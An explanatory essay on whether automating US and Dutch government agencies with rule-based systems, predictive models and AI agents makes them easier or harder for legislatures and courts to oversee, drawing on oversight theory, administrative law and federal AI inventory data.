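# Does automating government agencies with AI make them easier or harder to oversee?

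## How legislatures oversee agencies, and what AI now does inside them

Legislatures pass laws in general terms and leave government agencies to apply them, for example by deciding who qualifies for a disability benefit, which factory gets a permit, or which tax return needs a closer look. Legislative oversight is how legislatures check that work. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2022), a guide for members of the US Congress and their staff from Congress's research service, defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of the executive and its implementation of policy, a definition it takes from a 1993 congressional committee. Congress does this through hearings, audits, reporting requirements, conditions on funding, and casework, which is help for individual constituents who have trouble with an agency.

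Legislatures developed these tools to oversee human officials. Agencies now give some of those officials' work to software, and some of that software no longer follows rules that anyone wrote down. Whether this makes agencies easier or harder to oversee depends partly on why legislatures already have trouble overseeing them.

### Delegation and drift

Political scientists treat delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Here the legislature is the principal and the agency is the agent. The agency knows more than the legislature about what it is doing, which becomes a problem if it also wants something different. An agency that shared the legislature's aims would put its knowledge to good use, and the legislature would soon catch an agency that had other aims but no hidden knowledge. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic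 Accountability*, argue that delegation amounts to abdication when the agency has so much hidden knowledge that legislators cannot tell its useful actions from its harmful ones, and so do not know when to use their power to reward or punish it.

Suppose a legislature creates an allowance for people "too ill to work", and the members who voted for it wanted doubtful cases decided in the claimant's favour. Managers at the benefits office worry about their backlog and newspaper stories on fraud, so they tell caseworkers to demand a second medical letter whenever the evidence in a file looks weak. Many claimants give up. This departure from what the enacting legislature wanted is called bureaucratic drift.

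Now suppose that the office applies the law as the legislature intended, until an election brings in a government that dislikes the allowance. A new head of the office tells caseworkers to read "too ill to work" as "unable to do any job whatever", and they do exactly that. The law's effect has changed because different politicians control the office, even though nobody has amended the law. This is called coalitional drift. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) describes a real case at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Enforcement fell drastically after President Reagan's appointee Michael Connolly took over the agency's Office of General Counsel and directed the staff to do less. Congress had not changed the law, and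 the agency had not changed its formal regulations.

More obedient caseworkers would help limit bureaucratic drift in the benefits office. They would not limit coalitional drift, and might make it worse, because the new head's reading would take effect sooner. More is at stake with both kinds of drift when software applies one criterion to every file, because whoever sets the criterion sets it for the whole office at once.

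### Police patrols and fire alarms

Critics have long complained that Congress neglects oversight, and members' own answers give the complaint some support. In a 1993 survey described in the Wilson Center's *Congressional Oversight Rules*, 72 per cent of members reported spending little or almost no time on oversight. But McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) had already argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress seemed to neglect oversight because observers had failed to count a kind it was doing that took less effort.

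McCubbins and Schwartz called the familiar kind police-patrol oversight, in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress instead sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, object to them and seek a remedy, and members step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz thought a rational legislator would usually prefer fire alarms. A patrol spends time on decisions that have nothing wrong with them and still misses violations outside the sample, whereas an alarm leaves most of the searching to people with a stake in the result. Responding to complaints also earns members more credit, since constituents are more likely to remember a member who fixed a problem than one who found a batch of files in order. And because statutes are often vague, an auditor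 who pulled a hundred files from the benefits office might find a hundred requests for a second letter, each of them defensible, while an association of claimants would know within weeks that sick people were giving up.

An alarm is useful only if legislators can believe it, and the people who sound alarms have their own interests. An industry group, for example, may call a sensible regulation a disaster. Earlier scholars tended to assume either that expert officials would mislead legislators or that oversight would stop them. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) set out to derive the conditions under which each assumption holds. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* gives a version of the model.

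The model represents policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. The legislature knows where its preferred policy and existing policy fall on this line, but not where the agency's proposal falls. An informed party, called the fire alarm, reports that the proposal is better or worse for the legislature than existing policy, but it may lie. A verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and a fire alarm caught lying receives a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself, called a police patrol, before it accepts or rejects the proposal.

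In a hypothetical example, the legislature's ideal point is 0.3 and existing policy is at 0.6, so a proposal between 0 and 0.6 is an improvement and anything above 0.6 is worse. If the penalty for lying is 0.4 and the chance of verification is 0.25, the expected penalty is 0.1. In the model, the most anyone can gain from a change in policy is the distance between the old policy and the new one, so lying about a proposal within 0.1 of existing policy never gains more than the expected penalty. A legislature that hears a proposal is "better" can therefore rule out every position from 0.6 to 0.7. It cannot rule out 0.9, because the gain from lying about a change that large could exceed the expected penalty. If the chance of verification doubles, the legislature can rule out positions up to 0.8.

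Besides penalties and verification, Lupia and McCubbins identify two other conditions that help a legislature learn from alarms. One is similar aims, since a party that wants what the legislature wants has little reason to deceive it. The other is visible effort. If an agency has spent a year on public notice, comments and redrafting to change a rule, the legislature can infer that the change matters to the agency and is not trivial. Outside a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. With none of the four, the legislature learns nothing from alarms, and if patrols also cost too much, it has in effect abdicated. Lupia and McCubbins think Congress has done a good deal to create these conditions, for example by widening the right to sue agencies and by setting up its own audit body, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which can check what agencies and their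 critics tell it.

Their model is about people, but automation seems likely to affect two of its terms. A stored log of what a system did could make verification more likely, provided that someone outside the agency can obtain and read it. The signal from costly action may weaken, because an agency might be able to change a software threshold in an afternoon, whereas retraining several thousand caseworkers is slow and conspicuous.

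### Whether Congress controls agencies at all

The model gives conditions for control but not how often they hold. The pessimistic view goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that officials protect their position by keeping their knowledge secret, at the expense of elected bodies. Optimists point to the legislature's control over budgets, appointments and jurisdictions. The evidence is patchy. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Yet *Agency Design and Political Control* reports almost no empirical work showing a link between how Congress designs an agency and how responsive the agency is to politicians. The article attributes this gap to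 a basic difficulty of research design, not to lack of interest.

Oversight depends on motive as well as information. Committees tend to oversee the executive less when their own party holds the White House, according to Reynolds and Maehr (2023) in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*. But in hearings from 1946 to 2010, MacDonald and McGrath found that committees were as busy in the first session after their party regained full control of government as they were under divided government. They suggest that the committees were using friendly new appointees to undo the previous president's policies. Congress can probably steer agencies when it has both information and a reason to act, but it often lacks one of them. Better records from automated systems could supply information, but they would not give a committee a reason to embarrass its own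 president.

### Three kinds of system

"AI in government" covers kinds of software that pose quite different problems for overseers. A rule-based system applies fixed rules that people wrote. Australia's welfare agency used one in the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year and raised debts where the averages did not match what the person had reported. A predictive model scores cases by patterns in past data. For example, the US Department of Justice has listed machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington research institute Brookings.

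An AI agent uses a language model and software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Clear examples in government are hard to find. The closest one highlighted in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* is a voicebot for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) call centres. A voicebot would count as an agent if it could also look up the caller's claim, request a missing document and change the record, but not if it only answered questions.

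In the invented benefits office, a rule-based system might require a second medical letter whenever the first was more than ninety days old. A predictive model would score each claim and send the high scorers for extra checks. An AI agent could read the whole file, write to the doctor, weigh the reply and draft the decision. An auditor can read the ninety-day rule and disagree with it, but may not be able to do the same with a score. Brookings points out that administrators can trace the logic step by step when an ordinary database query gives an odd result, but may be unable to explain or even reproduce the reasoning when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites further difficulties with agents, including their speed and scale, the way several of them may interact, and people's limited understanding of how they reach decisions. *Oversight Structures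 for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on interviews with civil servants, found that agents worsen public bodies' existing problems with digital governance.

### How much AI US agencies use

US law requires most federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the latest governmentwide inventory in April 2026, covering 3,611 uses in 2025. Agencies classed 445 of these (12.3 per cent) as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or similarly significant effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of the 445, by Government Executive's count.

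The total overstates how much AI is in use, because it includes projects that agencies are still developing or have retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number in deployment or pilot at 1,818. Estimates of growth also differ. Government Executive reports a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports 69 per cent, which implies about 2,130 uses that year. The 1,757 figure is probably an early, incomplete count. Even 69 per cent overstates the growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency was reporting more fully and had not greatly changed what it did.

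The mix varies with each agency's work:

| Agency | Main area, as Brookings groups the uses | Uses in that area | Share of the agency's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | service delivery and benefits processing | 17 | 52% |
| Department of Homeland Security | law enforcement | 86 | 36% |
| Department of Justice | law enforcement | 170 | 54% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | health and medical services | 89 | 20% |
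| Department of Veterans Affairs | health and medical services | 166 | 45% |

An inventory entry may be a small experiment or a system that affects millions of people, so the counts are a poor measure of how many decisions AI affects. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) describes VA entries ranging from clinical tools that staff use during patient care to systems that help process benefits.

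The count also leaves out many uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. It lets agencies report everyday commercial uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarizing long reports and writing computer code. These uses are widespread. An OMB official said, according to FedScoop, that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. The list also omits AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, brought into agencies. The figure of 445 also depends on how agencies interpret "principal basis". In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls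 outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### What an overseer needs

Overseers need to see what an agency did, learn why, know who is responsible and get any problems corrected, whether they use an audit, a hearing or a lawsuit. Wilhelm and colleagues divide a committee's work into choosing an issue, getting information about it and deciding what to do with that information. The four needs concern what must exist inside the agency for the committee's work to have any effect.

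Automation could make it easier to see what an agency did, since software can record every input and output, while a caseworker's phone call may leave one line in a file. But it may make it harder to learn why the agency did it, for the reasons Brookings gives. Administrative law already deals with a similar problem, because judges and legislators often do not understand an expert agency's reasoning. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) argues that procedural requirements, such as "hard look" review, can partly make up for this. In hard look review, a court checks whether the agency examined the evidence and gave reasons for its choice.

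When an agency buys its AI system, responsibility is spread across more parties. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies principal-agent theory to public administration, observes that outside vendors and standardised tools reduce a principal's actual control. Brookings found contractors involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details. Automation can make mistakes easier or harder to correct. One change to a program can fix a fault in every later case, whereas a human office would have to retrain everybody, but the change does not help people the system has already refused. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that rollbacks may be impossible where an AI agent has taken irreversible actions.

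Automated agencies should be compared with real human agencies, which are also hard to oversee. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, an economic study that uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that public employees are especially difficult to monitor, that agencies compensate by hiring people who are biased against those they deal with, and that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A caseworker may not know, or may not admit, why one claimant seemed more credible than another. Agencies also do not always have careful officials with time to read every file. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the AI loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

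## Rules set in advance: statutes, procedures and reasons

A legislature cannot watch every decision an agency makes, but it can set rules in advance for how the agency makes them. When Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1977, it argued at length over how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should make rules, which the agency had until then done with few formalities. The new law required the EPA to keep a fuller written record and to state more clearly what it intended and why.

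Mathew McCubbins, who co-developed the fire-alarm theory, thinks Congress has political reasons for caring about such details. In a 1987 article, he, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy. Procedures make agencies collect information that politicians can use, while constituents and courts carry part of the burden of enforcement, according to Wikisum's summary, *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explained why politicians would rather bind an agency in advance than punish it afterwards.

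### Why punishment comes too late

They argue that a legislature often cannot undo what an agency has done, even when everyone can see it. In a simplified version, policy runs along the same line from 0 to 1 as in the fire-alarm model. The House of Representatives prefers 0.2, the Senate 0.3 and the President 0.8, and any of them can block a new law. They agree on a statute at 0.4, but the agency applies it as if it were 0.6. The House and Senate want to return to 0.4, but the President prefers 0.6 and vetoes the correction. No new law can overrule the agency anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, because any move would make one of the three worse off. If the agency goes as far as 0.9, all three want a change, but the President will accept nothing below 0.7, so the new law is still far from the 0.4 they originally agreed on.

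The model leaves out veto overrides and assumes the encounter happens only once. It also suggests why Congress should care more about procedure than the President does. A President can replace the head of an agency or issue an executive order without asking either chamber.

McCubbins and colleagues think the best protection is a statute that specifies what the agency must achieve and how. Congress cannot write one when the right policy depends on technical knowledge or on facts that keep changing, so it relies on procedure instead. In formal rulemaking, the most demanding kind, an agency announces that it is considering a change and invites views. It often has to publish a provisional rule and invite views again. It then holds a hearing where opponents can cross-examine witnesses, and publishes its evidence and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

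All this takes time, which helps politicians because the groups that stand to lose can alert their representatives while the old policy is still in force and before the new one has supporters. Procedure also determines who must supply the evidence. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, whereas a regulator must prove that a chemical is dangerous before banning it. This lets Congress favour patients in one field and manufacturers in another without knowing which products will come up. McCubbins and colleagues call this "stacking the deck" for the groups that the enacting coalition wanted to protect. They expect an agency's policy to shift as those groups change their minds, without Congress having to pass a new law.

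The evidence for deck-stacking is weaker than the theoretical argument for it. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the comment process during a reform of physician fees in Medicare, the US health programme for older people. The agency responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to help. Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means, but a right to comment evidently does not guarantee that the intended beneficiaries benefit. It is safer to claim that procedures give warning and time to respond.

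### What software does to each step

Automation first threatens the advance warning that rulemaking procedures give politicians, because a changed software threshold, which perhaps five people know about, is much less conspicuous than new orders to several thousand caseworkers. If the agency can make that change without public notice, it can put the change into effect before politicians learn of it, which those procedures were supposed to prevent.

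Software can also shift the burden of proof without a change in the law. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) recounts how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that wrongly flagged thousands of people for fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. MiDAS was a rule-based system, and its design put the burden of proof on claimants. Software can also make the reasons for decisions less specific. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that as Dutch agencies computerised, standard blocks of text replaced the explanations that officials had written for individual decisions. A court can learn little from standard text about why a particular claimant was refused.

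But a legislature could use the same consistency for its own purposes. If a statute requires notice before a benefit stops, programmers can prevent the system from stopping a payment until the notice has gone out. No manager could make a human office comply as reliably. How much a legislature gains depends on how much of its law programmers can write into software.

### How tightly written instructions bind

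Some good examples support the claim that software obeys the law better than staff do. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once awarded student grants. The officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave women less than men because women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

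Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Each automated step required officials to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for grants, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. After that, a rule-based system assessed applications without being able to take into account whether a student had come by car, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

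Bovens and Zouridis accept that such a system applies the law almost perfectly, at least in large agencies that process thousands of similar cases. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when rule-based "expert systems" supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and staff relied on it too heavily. Partial automation may therefore be the worst arrangement for a legislature that wants its law applied as written.

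Most statutes do not contain instructions a programmer could simply copy. A law with an if/then structure converts easily into a decision tree, but a law that lists interests for an official to weigh does not. Somebody also has to decide what a phrase such as "too ill to work" means before software can apply it. McCubbins and colleagues would expect this problem to be common, because Congress turns to procedure when it cannot state the outcome it wants.

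Legislatures can make their laws more precise so that computers can apply them, as the Dutch parliament did in 1986, but this can leave officials less room to consider the circumstances of a case. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. After an automated system replaced individual judgment, the law no longer allowed this.

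Language models weaken the reply, since a designer no longer has to turn "too ill to work" into numbers. A model can read the phrase and the medical file and produce a judgment. Engstrom describes automation moving into consequential tasks that people had thought required too much discretion for a machine. But such an instruction constrains decisions less tightly than ordinary code does. The same words may produce different results after the supplier updates the model, and the office can learn how its instruction works in practice only by testing it on many files. The legislature therefore gets either a tight rule whose precise terms somebody else has set or a looser one that stays closer to its own words.

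### From caseworkers to designers

The people who define the rules precisely for the software now hold much of the power that caseworkers used to have. Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, after the officials who met citizens and decided their cases. In the system-level bureaucracy that replaces it, hardly anyone handles individual cases. Designers, legal staff and IT experts choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to connect. At the student grants agency, they built one reading of the travel expenses scheme into the software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

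This kind of automation was routine in the Netherlands by the mid-2010s. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions in 2014 and handled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns people filed each year.

Later research only partly supports the 2002 thesis. Zouridis and colleagues describe inspectors who kept some freedom by using their software strategically, and staff in complex areas of law who adjusted their inputs to get the result they wanted. A study by Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar found that discretion had stayed at the working level but become hidden. For an overseer this is arguably worse than open discretion, because the record shows a correctly applied rule but not that an official adjusted the facts. The engineers' freedom appears to have grown since 2000, because agencies that once commissioned one large system now let small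 teams keep proposing minor applications and links. Data analysts, a newer group, also have ample leeway.

Engstrom expects AI to shift discretion by giving managers more control over frontline staff, technologists more influence over lawyers and policy analysts, and private suppliers more influence over public officials. He thinks it is too early to tell whether frontline staff will lose discretion overall, because they also learn to work around the tools.

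Bovens and Zouridis regard writing such systems as a form of legislation. They want parliament to review how an agency will turn a new law into software before it does so, and agencies to publish their decision trees online. They note that the changes in their two cases came gradually, as ministers and members of parliament approved one budget or amendment after another, without an explicit debate on whether the changes were desirable.

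In American law, when a policy affects too many people for each to have a hearing beforehand, public comment on the rule traditionally stands in for those hearings. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers routinely change policy as they translate it into code, so people are subject to a different policy from the one the public commented on. She also argues that because the code is opaque, courts and the public can't find out how far it departs from the rule.

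### Is a threshold a rule?

Suppose the invented benefits office receives 200,000 claims a year, and a predictive model scores each one from 0 to 100 for the chance that its evidence is unreliable. Claims that score 80 or more, 10 per cent of the total, need a second medical letter. An administrator then lowers the threshold to 70, which raises the share to 18 per cent and the number of people who need a second letter from 20,000 to 36,000. If a quarter of the extra 16,000 give up, 4,000 people lose the allowance because of the lower threshold.

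An office that used an AI agent could do something similar by adding one line to the prompt, its written instructions to the language model. The line might tell the agent to treat any medical letter more than ninety days old as weak evidence. The office would not know how many claimants the change affected until it ran the new prompt on old files.

American law has a test that might settle whether the public should have a say. Agencies must put a policy through notice and comment if it binds lower-level staff, or if people outside the agency see it as binding. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom develops an idea from Engstrom and Ho (2019) and applies this test to algorithms. An algorithm counts as a rule if it makes the decision or dictates it to staff, but not if it gives a score or recommendation to someone who can override it in practice. On this view,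 the office needs to invite comment if a score of 70 triggers the demand automatically, but not if caseworkers see the score and make up their own minds.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) set a precedent for treating a decision formula this way in the 1970s, when it drew up a grid for disability claims. A judge at the agency established facts about the claimant's disability and past work, then read the result off a chart. Engstrom calls the grid a coarse algorithm. The SSA put it through notice and comment, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Heckler v. Campbell* in 1983 because claimants could still present information about themselves before the judge applied the chart.

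The argument for public comment follows from the theory of procedural control. A new threshold changes who gets the allowance, just as a new regulation would, and public comment would warn the claimants' association before 4,000 people had given up. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls such design choices "invisible policymaking" and argues that some of them may need formal rulemaking. It calls the question urgent because the SSA is centralising its claims processing and introducing automated tools.

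Opponents of public comment argue that it is too rigid. An agency can change a rule only by making another rule, so a threshold that turned out to be too harsh would stay in place until the agency had gone through the process again. Engineers normally adjust a system many times as they learn how it behaves, and agencies might avoid useful tools if every adjustment took months. In enforcement, publishing a threshold would also help people stay just below it.

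An office could also evade the test by adding a caseworker who approves every recommendation and then calling the system advisory, although the Dutch grants officials with their button show how little such approval can mean. Federal law also has a large gap, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to public benefits from its comment requirement. A benefits agency may therefore not have to seek public comment unless another statute or its own policy requires it.

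Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 looks like a rule, since it deliberately sends thousands more people through an extra test. It would look less like one if the supplier had updated the model and the office had moved the threshold only to keep flagging the same 10 per cent. An agency could avoid much of the rigidity by inviting comment on the threshold's purpose and on the range within which staff may move it. It would still have to decide how much to disclose. A description of the data and the model would satisfy some critics, while others want the code so that they can run their own tests.

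### AI in the writing of rules

Federal employees have also used AI for years to develop regulations, according to experts at a July 2026 panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the example of sorting public comments. Contractors used to photocopy thousands of comments, cut them up and put the pieces into categories. Software now does the sorting quickly and rather well.

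Faster sorting could strengthen the comment process, since an agency that can find the one useful objection among 50,000 letters has less excuse for missing it. But whoever sets the categories influences what officials read. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned the panel that officials could tell a system to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He was extrapolating from the cancelled humanities grants, which government staff had screened with ChatGPT, and cited no case of an agency filtering comments this way. If the prompt were stored and a court could obtain it, it would at least prove that such an instruction was given, whereas a contractor sorting comments by hand might leave no record.

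Other speakers expected AI to take over more of the work and speed up the Trump administration's efforts to cut regulations. The panel's sponsor, the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, is a left-leaning group that favours regulation, so its speakers had reason to stress the dangers. AI can make a repeal faster to draft, but it does not remove the legal steps that follow. An agency generally has to use notice and comment to repeal a rule that was made that way. If an agency publishes a hundred proposed repeals in the time it once needed for ten, the greater strain may fall on the groups that are supposed to warn of problems.

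### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

An agency that makes or repeals a rule has to defend that decision in court with the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. Under the standard test, called hard look review, the agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) when it rejected the repeal of a car safety requirement.

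Judges seldom ask whether those reasons were the officials' real ones. In 2019, however, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The department had cited enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, but the Court concluded from the evidence that this reason was contrived.

AI makes contrived reasons easier to produce, because a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, however officials reached it. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, told the July panel that heavy reliance on AI could bring agencies more trouble in court. If nobody knows what steps a system took, she argued, a judge may struggle to decide whether the agency engaged in reasonable decision-making. Tech Policy Press points out that systems which guide officials through a decision also shape the record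 that courts later review. For example, if a summary leaves out an awkward medical report, the official may never consider it.

Engstrom expects courts to be more forgiving. They usually ask only that an agency's model bear a reasonable relationship to the data, and they have not required agencies to disclose their code. He thinks the current Supreme Court would probably approve even an opaque system for disability claims if the SSA had put a general description of it through notice and comment. The SSA defended its original grid partly by citing expertise built up over many years, some of which it could not present as statistics. If a court accepted such expertise from human officials but demanded extensive testing of software, agencies would have a reason to prefer human judgment, which would be examined less.

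McFerran and Engstrom may both be right, but about different cases. If an official uses AI to find evidence and then gives reasons that the evidence supports, a court can review those reasons as it would any others. The official is in a weaker position after adopting the AI system's conclusion with only the system's own explanation to offer, because neither the official nor the judge can tell whether that explanation describes how the system reached its result.

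### Deciding what to hand over

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo looks to the same body of law for guidance on what people should let AI decide. He writes about governing AI itself, such as setting the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly, but the reasoning also applies to government offices.

Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must speak very clearly when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. People should delegate for specific purposes, keep some questions for themselves, require the system to give reasons and consider public input, and have an accountable person give final approval to important proposals. In the benefits office, an AI agent might gather evidence and draft decisions under a published definition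 of "too ill to work", while officials kept control of the definition.

These limits may be loose in practice, because American courts have almost never struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle, and a test of the same strength would let an office delegate nearly anything. Procedures also work on agencies partly because officials dislike losing in court and change their habits to avoid it. Software has no such motive, so the people who maintain it would have to make any changes after a lost case. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. He also sees a possible advantage over human agencies, since researchers may learn to inspect a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, which they cannot do with an official's mind.

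Engstrom doubts that legislatures will enact demanding new rules for most government AI. One obstacle is deciding which systems the rules should cover. A New York City task force spent weeks debating whether its remit included Excel spreadsheets. Narrow definitions miss crude systems such as MiDAS, which have done much of the known harm, and broad ones take in nearly everything a modern government does. Automation's successes are another obstacle. The SSA, where some judges have granted disability benefits in 10 per cent of cases and others in 90 per cent, has built software that checks draft decisions for errors. In what he calls a realist view, Engstrom therefore expects judges to work out most of the law on government AI case by case, by adapting existing doctrine.

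Existing doctrine leaves many agency decisions without court review. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have mostly refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone, and later cases extended this protection to nearly all enforcement choices. A challenge to an algorithm that picks targets for investigation would almost certainly fail. Yet one reason for the doctrine was that scattered decisions by many officials gave courts nothing definite to examine, and an algorithm gives them something definite. Engstrom sees an argument for reopening the question. He also cautions that allowing challenges to all enforcement decisions would overwhelm the courts, while allowing challenges only to automated ones would discourage agencies from using tools that might treat people more fairly.

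He also considers rewarding agencies for good practice. Courts could defer to the reading of the law that an agency's software applies, if the agency had designed the system carefully and kept testing it after launch. This would cover the many small choices engineers make between the first approval and the first lawsuit, which comment periods and court cases tend to miss. But agencies might learn to document careful design without doing it. The idea also lost its best legal basis in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

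## Public lists of the AI that agencies use

Claimants cannot challenge AI scores, and committees cannot hold hearings on AI systems, without knowing they exist. The main remedy in the United States is a yearly inventory in which agencies list the AI they use. President Trump required agencies to publish these inventories in a December 2020 executive order, and Congress made the requirement law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the detailed requirements.

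GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the early inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported any AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration and border agencies, was one of the 15. Its inventory contained two cybersecurity uses, and officials admitted one was not AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DHS has since published much fuller lists, which journalists and campaigners have examined closely.

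### What agencies must report

For each use, OMB asks the agency to report the problem it wants to solve, the system's outputs, the date it went into operation, the supplier, the data behind the model and any demographic variables it uses. The list also covers AI embedded in other software, and research if the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals. An agency may withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but it may not do so to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment. OMB receives the entries that an agency withholds from the public, so the White House may know of systems that a member of Congress cannot find online.

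Agencies must answer further questions about high-impact uses that are fully deployed. These cover testing before launch, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring for harm, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and public feedback. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that a safeguard exists without giving evidence that it works.

The entry for Mobile Fortify shows how little these lists can reveal. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use the app to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) quotes ICE's answer on monitoring: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results or error rate. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another agency,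 Customs and Border Protection (CBP), operates. Hendrix's *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) recounts that the news site 404 Media had documented a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice.

### Who decides that a system is high-impact

Agencies classify their own systems, and they have a reason to keep them out of the high-impact category because the safeguards take time and money. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement and many that rely on biometrics. An agency can overturn this presumption, and avoid the extra safeguards, by determining that the system's output is not "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects.

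FedScoop reported that, in the governmentwide inventory of April 2026, agencies had determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. DHS did this often. Hendrix counted 238 uses in DHS's January 2026 list, of which DHS classed 55 as high-impact, 134 as not high-impact and 49 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". The explanation was usually that the tool only supports a human decision.

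One of the 49 is a camera tower on the border that detects objects, identifies which are people and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" them. Froude (2026) replies in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. She works for Democracy Forward, which litigates against the Trump administration, but she seems right about this example. Unlike a caseworker who can read a whole file and overrule a score, an agent has no alert to overrule when the tower misses someone. Froude also argues that people cannot unsee an AI output, so it always becomes part of the basis for their next action. That argument is too broad, since it would also apply to an ordinary search engine.

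ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, is harder to judge. DHS says it extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers then check the addresses. But according to a user guide that 404 Media obtained, ELITE also produces a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a confidence score for their address. If officers use the map to choose where to go, the tool does more than DHS implied when it gave its reason for exempting it.

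Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI plays any part in a decision. Agencies would find that test harder to evade, but it would also cover many more tools, and officials might start treating the safeguards as paperwork.

The share of uses in the riskier category fell from roughly 16 per cent in 2024, under the Biden administration's definitions, to 12 per cent in 2025. One cause is the new definition. Another is NASA's much longer list, almost none of which is high-impact. Without that list, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent.

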